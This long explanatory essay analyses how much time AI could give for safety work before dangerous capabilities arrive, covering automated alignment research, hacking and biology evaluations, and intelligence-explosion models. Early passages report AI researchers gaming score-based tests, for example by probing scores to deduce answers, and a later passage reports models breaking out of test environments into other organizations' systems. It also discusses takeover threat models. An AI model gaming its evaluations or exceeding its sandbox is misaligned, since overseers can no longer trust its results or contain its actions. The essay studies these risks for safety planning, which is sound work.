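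Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the methods carried over unevenly to mathematics and code. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made the student worse at code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and found no significant gain. They suspected that their simple way of drawing out the model's preferences was the cause, but noted that the AI systems tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

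The AI systems also cheated. On math problems, one ignored the teacher and gave the most common answer, after finding that it was usually right. On coding problems, some ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out which answers were correct. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the AI systems found new ones.

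Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which it described as unusually well suited to automation. The result fits the January forecast's emphasis on feedback, because it shows that AI can already do useful safety research where people can supply a good score. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing tests that AIs doing the research cannot game.

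A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. In it, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduced ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Each method got about half an hour on one chip. The best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for gaming a reward) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on tests the AI systems had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

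Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The AI systems overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison doesn't show whether people or AI systems do better research under equal conditions, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But giving the AI systems a human idea to start from made no difference to their results, which is evidence that they no longer need expert direction on this kind of problem.

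The study also came closer to what the window is supposed to allow, which is a weaker AI helping to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while the version of Opus that Anthropic released closed 72 percent. The scores cover only the ten failures in the study, and Anthropic acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them. Another version of the paper is more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

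Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on harder problems. A team that can test a method in half an hour can run 1,440 tests on one chip in a 30-day month. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked on its own for three days, the team can run only ten. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The commenter on the January forecast had expected long tasks to slow capability research more. Who is right depends on whether short tests can reveal how an AI will behave over days or weeks, and nobody has yet shown that they can for the most dangerous failures.

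### Hacking and biology

The window also depends on when AI acquires abilities that can do great harm. Hacking was the clearest case in 2026. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders gain a lot just from finding flaws, since they can then fix them.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months). Someone planning by that trend would have expected this level of skill around November.

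The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws found was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked.

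In this field, the ability that helps defenders seems to have come first. The lead may not last long, because attacking skills are improving quickly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

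Defenders benefit from helpful abilities arriving first only if they get the new models before attackers do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed developers could no longer keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users. A head start also achieves little if organizations are slow to install security fixes.

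In biology, the order may be less favorable. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, point out that defenders can use a new model to patch software before attackers get it, but have no equally quick way to protect people against a new virus. They report that AI systems can already design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory methods.

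A model that does well on questions may not be able to help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of that help with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their usual filters for dangerous content.

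Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

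So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners, so it is weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained virologist. The models it used are now well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Still, the trial suggests that in 2025 people with good advice also needed practical skill to make a virus. Practical work also slows defenders, who need laboratories and factories to turn a vaccine design into doses.

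### Where the need for safety work peaks

The amount of safety work needed also changes as AI advances. Some researchers use the term "safety tax" for how much a developer must invest in safety to keep a system of a given capability safe. One argument is that this tax rises and then falls, peaking at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is better than people at research and strategy but not yet vastly better.

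On this view, an AI about as smart as people has few ways to threaten humanity's survival. It would struggle to build an independent base of power. Running its own leading AI laboratory would take an enormous number of chips, which it would have to hide. If it tried to steer an AI company from within, it would have to outwit staff who controlled the hardware and were watching for such attempts.

By the time AI is far beyond human ability, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. Developers may know how to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision. People will also understand the dangers better, and rivals will find it easier to agree on expensive precautions.

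In the middle period, AI is strong enough to take over, but alignment methods are still immature. Some kinds of research are also most likely to advance faster than others during this period. Earlier, people do too much of the work for any field to go much faster than the rest. Later, AI can do every kind of research, and the balance depends on where people direct computing power. At moderate superintelligence, AI may have transformed capability research while still lacking the judgment that good safety research needs. The imbalance could instead favor safety, but people can't count on that.

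The weakest part of this argument is the fall after the peak. It depends on moderately superintelligent systems doing much of the alignment research, which assumes that people can trust them when trust is hardest to justify. The tax is not trivial for weaker systems either. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

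If the tax does peak there, the window closes while the need for safety work is still rising. AI systems inside the window would have to prepare for successors that are harder to align than they are. An early lead for automated safety research and AI help with agreements between rivals would be especially valuable, because both could lower the peak or make it easier to do the work it requires.

### A window for each danger and each use

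The evidence does not support a single date at which AI becomes helpful or dangerous. By 2026, AI could do safety research that had a reliable score, while open-ended alignment research remained much harder to automate. It could find software flaws well before it became as good at exploiting them. For engineered viruses, the design skills may arrive long before the defenses are ready. Each pairing of a danger with something that could reduce it has its own window. With invented dates, they might look like this:

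| Danger | Arrives in month | What could reduce it | Arrives in month | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can hack most software | 4 | AI that finds and fixes flaws | 0 | 4 months |
| AI that helps beginners make a virus | 10 | AI that speeds up vaccine production | 12 | None |
| AI that could take over | 18 | AI that fixes measurable alignment failures | 3 | 15 months |
| AI that could take over | 18 | AI that does open-ended alignment research | 16 | 2 months |

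Halving the speed of progress would double the three windows in this example, but viruses would still have no window. The danger would exist without the remedy for four months instead of two, unless people used the extra time to build defenses without AI.

Changing the order in which helpful and dangerous abilities arrive can help in cases where changing the speed of takeoff can't. The January forecast suggests that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it for capabilities research. It also urges safety researchers to build better tests now, so that AI can contribute to more of their field as soon as it is able.

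## How fast could AI that improves its own software close the window?

The software-only feedback loop could close the window much sooner once AI does the work of human AI researchers. A developer with a fixed stock of chips uses some of them to run AI systems that look for better algorithms, cleaner training data or faster ways to run a model. Each improvement lets the same chips run more of these AI researchers, or better ones, which then look for the next improvement. But the easy improvements are found first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates if the research workforce grows faster than the work needed for each improvement, and slows down otherwise.

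Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show both outcomes with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

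Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third takes four researchers just over a month. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before. The total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are, so the toy model reaches infinite efficiency at eight months. Eth and Davidson don't believe this would happen, since physical limits would slow progress first. The threshold between the two outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

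### The doubling-time formula

Researchers describe the same contest with a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires research effort to double 1/r times, which means growing by a factor of 2^(1/r). In the meantime the workforce has doubled, so the work takes half as long as it otherwise would:

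time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when the number of papers triples and 1.7 when it grows by half.

Ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand. The effective compute behind leading AI systems has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, counting both new chips and better software, so a thousandfold gain is about three years of progress at the recent rate. If the first doubling after full automation of AI research takes one month, the formula gives these times:

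| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | Last five doublings | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 43.6 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 months | 2.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 1 week | 2.7 months |

Nobody knows how much effective compute separates the opening of the window from its close. If the gap were a thousandfold and the window opened at full automation, the last column would give the window's length. At r = 1.2, it would barely reach the six months that Ajeya Cotra considers the minimum for her plan to redirect AI labor to safety. The value of r also determines how much time people would have with the more capable systems. They would have more than three and a half years with AI from the upper half of the range at r = 0.7, but only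 a week at r = 3.

A self-improvement loop that is slowing down can still be fast at first. At r = 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this with the present rate of improvement in AI, which comes from new chips as well as new software, and point out that the 32-fold rise would start from systems that can already do all AI research. An agreement to stop adding chips at that point would not stop capability from rising.

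The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In practice, they duplicate each other's work and compete for the chips they need for experiments. A fuller version multiplies the exponent by a number p, which says how many times the pace doubles when the workforce doubles:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At p = 0.3, a typical estimate, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23 percent, which weakens both acceleration and deceleration. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take 15.4 months at r = 0.7, 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 5.8 months at r = 3. Over this range, the starting pace matters about as much as r. If the first doubling took three months, all of these times would triple.

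### Estimates of r

Researchers can try to measure r now, because people are already doing the research that AI would take over. They need to know how fast software has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown. Among the fields that Epoch AI has analyzed, Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to leading AI systems. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

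These figures measure how efficiently software does a fixed task. They leave out gains from better fine-tuning and from giving a model tools, and most of the value of abilities that no earlier system had. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might justify doubling r, and their best guess was 1 to 4. But people in all these fields had more computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. That range leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

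Newer estimates haven't settled this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, based on training efficiency and the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts them at about 1, because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated higher returns, at 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for image recognition.

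Ho and Whitfill themselves warn against relying on such numbers, arguing in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realize. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from other fields, and counting one company's staff misses what it learned from universities and competitors. If effort grew faster than the counts show, the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that a company could run, though they say it would be expensive. The company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and see how much each team achieves.

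### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned these uncertainties into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research, holds its chips constant from then on, and lets the software improve itself. Besides p, three uncertain quantities drive the result:

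| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the pace of software progress at full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r just after full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |

To estimate the jump in the pace of software progress, Davidson and Houlden defined full automation as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor. Answers from a survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would become about 10 times faster, or 28 times faster when the researchers added up separate sources of gain. A simple economic model gave a figure of 15. In this model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8-fold because they get in each other's way, while thinking 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold.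 Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

They reached their r by adjusting the 1.4 estimated for image recognition. They first doubled it to 2.8, because better training yields more capable AI as well as cheaper AI, and then raised it to 4 to include gains made after initial training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers have been finding easy gains at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do if the hardware stopped growing. The last cut, to 1.2, allows for improvements getting harder to find before full automation arrives. Each adjustment is partly guesswork, and a slightly larger cut anywhere would put r below 1, meaning that progress would slow down instead of accelerating. This is why they give acceleration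 only about a 60 percent chance.

Davidson and Houlden then drew values at random from these ranges many times. They measured the results in years of total AI progress at the recent rate, from chips and software together:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to 60 and 20 percent and ask readers not to trust even those figures closely. Three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so a window spanning that much progress would more likely than not last less than a year if it opened at full automation, with a 41 percent chance of lasting less than four months.

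The initial jump accounts for much of this. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one year requires software to improve six times as fast. About 60 percent of their range for the jump lies above six, so a single jump followed by a constant pace would give nearly the same result as the full simulation. The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, three years of progress would fit into four months only 21 percent of the time, about half as often as in the simulation. Someone who thinks r is below 1 but accepts the estimates of the jump therefore still has reason to expect a short window.

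The simulation holds the number of chips fixed, but companies would probably keep adding them, which would make progress faster. It also leaves out pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess legal risk, all of which would slow progress. It therefore describes a developer that makes no attempt to use the window. A developer that stopped to test each new system would have more time, though how much more would depend on its rivals.

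### How much room software has

Acceleration cannot last forever, because there is a limit to what software can do with a given amount of computing power. Davidson and Houlden estimated how far away that limit is by comparing AI with the human brain. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10²⁸ operations to train, about eight times as many as Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. A person's lifetime of learning takes something like 10²⁴ operations. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about ten thousand, give or take a factor of a hundred.

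They then asked how far human learning is from the best that is possible:

| What AI could improve on | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| People don't live long enough to train their brains fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| People spend most of their time on things unrelated to AI research | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material is far from ideal | 3 to 300 times |
| Biology restricts how brains can be wired and how they learn | 3 to 100 times |
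| No one person has all the best human mental traits | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution didn't find the best rules for learning | 3 to 30 times |
| People can share thoughts only through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these come to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ in case they had counted some gains twice. They admit that the estimates involve a lot of guesswork. The estimates also far exceed the largest gain in training efficiency they found on record, which was about a hundredfold over three years.

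Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only acceleration could continue for more than one tenfold gain. At r = 1.2, with the first doubling taking a month, a tenfold gain would take about three months. If software then stopped improving, AI would move through the rest of a thousandfold window only as fast as new chips allowed, and people would have years to use it.

The disagreement about acceleration is narrower than the gap between 10 and 10¹¹ suggests. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r declines steadily as software approaches its limit. Starting from 1.2 with room for a 10¹¹-fold gain, r falls to 1 after a gain of less than a hundredfold, and progress slows from there. Most of the remaining room matters because it lets progress stay fast for a long time even as it slows. To argue that the window would stay open, the critics need to show that software progress would nearly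 stop after a tenfold gain.

### Can AI researchers make up for a lack of chips?

The shortage of chips for experiments limits how much safety work AI researchers can do, and it would slow capability research too. If a company has far more ideas than it can test, adding researchers achieves little, and AI's improvement of its own software could stall.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labor can replace the chips used for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, research can keep growing on labor alone. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits the pace of research, however much labor is added. Davidson and Houlden assumed that σ is 1, which means there is no limit, but each doubling of labor raises research input by only 41 percent.

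Epoch AI objected that any acceleration would end when chips became the bottleneck, and that nobody has a good estimate of when that would be. Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. He calculated that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold and no more. If labor and chips start out equally important, the general rule is:

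maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. Applying the maximum speed-up to that figure gives the shortest time in which software alone could improve a thousandfold:

| σ | Maximum speed-up | Shortest doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32 times | 6 days | 2 months |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 6 weeks | 15 months |
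| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 months | 30 months |

The real times would be longer than those in the table, because improvements get harder to find. Still, the table shows that only a severe shortage of chips would keep the window open for long. At 0.83, the objection is correct but the window might still close within a few months, while at 0.5 people would have years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They reasoned that if chips and labor can replace each other, companies should use more chips per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. The companies did, and the estimate was 2.58, which means labor can easily replace chips.

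A second version of the calculation gave the opposite result. As models grow, a realistic experiment needs more computing power, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could afford. Computing power had become much cheaper, but the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. Their estimate for σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

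Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data are weak evidence. They had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs about 10 percent. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if it were equally wrong in every year, but both results could be badly off if the true ratio changed over time.

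Those who expect a fast takeoff have several answers to the objection. One is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. This works as long as the experiments can stay the same size. If each has to involve a model close to the best in existence, the experiments grow as fast as efficiency does, and the company can run no more of them than before.

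So the dispute is largely about how much researchers can learn from small models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and focus on methods that need little computing, such as prompting. Davidson and Houlden add that the largest training runs have grown about as fast as companies' stocks of chips, so the number of experiments at that scale has not increased, yet progress has continued.

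Some evidence favors the skeptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that training efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many of the best ideas help only at large scale, small experiments won't reveal them. Eth and Davidson also concede that a shortage of chips slows researchers' progress, which lowers r.

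The maximum speed-up is also uncertain, because it depends on the starting point used in the formula. A company with the same chips as today's companies but only one slow researcher could put its own situation into the formula and conclude that unlimited labor would make it at most 32 times faster. Today's companies, with thousands of researchers, are surely more than 32 times faster than that company already. Unless labor and chips happen to be in balance right now, the true maximum could be well above or well below 32.

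### Waiting for the next model to train

Training a leading model takes months, which also limits how fast AI can improve its own software. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, training takes two months and efficiency improves thirtyfold. The company could cut the training time to a third and still train the next model with ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden added this tradeoff to their simulation by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. This changed the chances of compressing three or ten years of progress into one year by no more than two percentage points.

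Training time cannot keep halving forever. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this limit prevents progress from becoming infinite by any date. The usual equations can reach infinity on a fixed date, as in the toy model, because they treat improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into any period, and each adds a limited amount. Progress can still be faster than exponential for a while.

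Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the model good at research, and the gains would soon run out. Designing a better method for initial training takes months. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced people. In this scenario, it would then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds stopped getting shorter, and level off near some limit.

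A minimum time per round rules out the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't keep the window open for long unless the minimum is long. Suppose each round takes at least two weeks and improves the software fourfold. A thousandfold gain then takes five rounds, which could take as little as ten weeks. For the window to last six months, each round would have to take more than five weeks. Ord also warns that the more a system improves in each round, the fewer intermediate systems people see, and the less they can learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. In this example, there would be only four intermediate systems between the opening of the window and its close.

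### Gradual automation

All these estimates start at full automation. In practice, AI takes over research a piece at a time, and progress speeds up along the way, so the acceleration is spread over a longer period. Suppose the window opens before full automation, and AI gets through the first five of the window's ten doublings at twice the recent pace, which takes nine months. If the last five follow full automation, with r = 1.2 and the first of them taking a month, they would take four months in total. The window would then last 13 months instead of 6.3, and people could use the earlier period of noticeable but moderate acceleration to prepare for the faster progress that follows.

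Gradual automation does not necessarily slow the fastest period of progress. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which AI's contribution grows over five years, from a tenth more software progress to the full jump. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from 18 to 32 percent. They think it rose because this version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, which led them to give it a higher r of 1.7.

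Automation could also stall before it is complete, and the remaining human work would then limit the pace of research, just as human review limits safety research. In Tadepalli's model, the loop keeps accelerating only if AI improves in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

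Tadepalli estimated capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The tests measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. He estimates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60 percent of the research that still needs people. AI never has to do every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. With his 60 percent estimate, the returns for capability came to 3.45, well above the required 1. The returns for efficiency, which must also be above 1, came to 1.07.

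In Tadepalli's simulations, the loop became self-sustaining in 49 percent of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability that it will happen, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it tests only whether AI thought can replace human thought. Its most useful result is that the rate of efficiency improvement is worth measuring. The loop never sustained itself when that rate was in the slowest fifth of the range, but did so in 85 percent of cases when it was in the fastest fifth. Companies know far better than outsiders how fast their efficiency is improving, and could publish the rate.

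Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop already sustains itself. They calculated that it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, raised research effort by 15 percent. Even if engineers' generous reports are accurate, each point gained since early 2025 has raised research effort by only about 9 percent. The team expects this figure to be rising.

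Cunningham and colleagues also describe how the loop could start and then stop. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computing to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. For several months, such a spurt might look like the beginning of an explosion. They think a spurt like this is likely, because AI will get better at some parts of the work before others, and the parts where a computer can check the result are the easiest to improve.

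A spurt of that kind would bring AI closer to the end of the window without making it much better at safety work that is hard to check. But people would also see what a faster loop looks like while they could still respond.

### Chips that AI designs and builds

AI can speed up its own development fastest by improving software, but there are other ways. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, and helps produce more chips. The two chip loops give AI more computing power, which makes it better at the next round of work.

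Chip design has higher returns than software. In earlier work, Davidson estimated that r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the kind of chips that run AI, though he and Eth say these figures may be too high. At r = 5, each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take 14 months, the third would take eight months, and the whole series would take less than five years.

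Chip factories could not keep up with such a schedule. A software improvement can go into use the day it is found, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and some of the largest gains require new manufacturing machines. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chips, takes decades. AI could shorten this, but the machines would still have to be built and tested.

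Production depends on money, land and electricity as well. Part of this loop is already running, since better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months. They also note that people can easily slow this loop. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States.

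The hardware loops shorten the window much more when the software loop is weak. In the example with r = 0.7, software alone takes 53.5 months to improve a thousandfold. If computing power also doubles every seven months, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 21 months, even if the new chips don't speed up research. At r = 1.2, the same growth in computing power shortens the window only from 6.3 months to 6. Limits on chip production could therefore add a lot of time if the software loop is weak, but very little if it is strong.

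## How would an overhang shorten the window?

AI normally passes through every level of capability between the window's opening and close, however fast software improves. An overhang could let it skip some of them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls it an overhang when leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the same group, identifies computing power as the main source of such a jump. Unused software improvements and the untapped abilities of existing models can have the same effect.

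### Spare computing power

Developers usually raise training compute in steps. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson cited an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models had grown about fourfold a year. Suppose the window spans a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and a developer trains one model a year, each with four times the compute of the last. If one model is right at the start of the window, the next four fall inside it and the fifth lands just past the end. People can study each of the four and use it to prepare for the next.

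A developer that suddenly had 64 times as much compute could skip two of those models. With a thousand times as much, it could cross the whole window in a single training run.

Such a jump could happen without a pause beforehand if a government pooled several companies' chips, or if a rush of investment paid for a far larger training run than anyone had tried. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so one of them could in principle still acquire much more. Within a few years the leading developers may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend on how fast factories make new chips.

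### Software gains that nobody has used yet

A developer settles most of a model's design before a training run starts, and the run lasts months. Researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime, and the next run can include all of them at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer that had trained no large models for two years could get nine times as much from the same chips on its next one. A single idea can supply most of such a gain. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

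Improvements that nobody has found yet produce a jump only if someone finds them quickly, which could happen when a developer gets a large number of AI researchers all at once. How far those researchers could then improve the software depends on how much room for improvement is left, which Davidson and Houlden estimate as a factor of somewhere between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶.

### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

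A model can often do more than its developer has seen it do. Better prompts, extra training on a small set of examples, or software that lets the model use tools may bring out these abilities. Davidson reported that one such improvement often raises performance in a particular field more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a twentyfold increase takes a little over two years.

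The extra training behind these gains often takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, and a new prompt takes none. A developer might therefore test a model, find it safely inside the window, and release it, and someone might then write better tools that carry it past the closing threshold. There would be no new training run to prompt another round of tests, and the model would already be running on thousands of machines. A ban on large training runs wouldn't prevent this.

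The same methods can also make a model better at safety work. A developer that puts effort into elicitation before it trains the next model gets more use out of the current one and leaves less hidden ability for others to discover.

### A large workforce on the first day

Any of these jumps in capability could also bring a jump in research labor, because the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. Davidson gave an example in which the training chips could perform 40 million forward passes a second, where a forward pass is one run of the model that produces one token. He calculated this number from the training compute, much as Lukas Finnveden did for his estimate.

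If one pass were worth a second of an expert's thought, the chips could do the work of 40 million researchers. Davidson acknowledged that the first such AI might need a thousand passes to match that second, which would reduce the number to 40,000. By his count, only hundreds of people were then working to advance the best systems at AI companies. If AI gains the ability to do this research within a single training run, the company never has a period with just a few automated researchers when it could learn to supervise them.

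Suppose the number of copies rises a hundredfold and the company divides them between safety and capability work in the same proportions as before. If p, which measures how strongly extra researchers raise the pace, is 0.3 in both fields, each field advances about four times as fast. The window then lasts a quarter as long, and the safety researchers get through the same amount of research before it closes. But people's time to check the results and governments' time to react both shrink to a quarter.

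*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* links this workforce to the size of the overhangs. The model assumes that takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, which a developer can reach with more money, better chips or better software. A developer that gets there mostly by spending has more software improvements left to discover and a larger training cluster, which can run more copies of the AI to find them. In the model, tripling the rate at which developers scale up spending before takeoff more than doubles the peak speed of takeoff, but raises it by only a tenth if the extra copies are left out.

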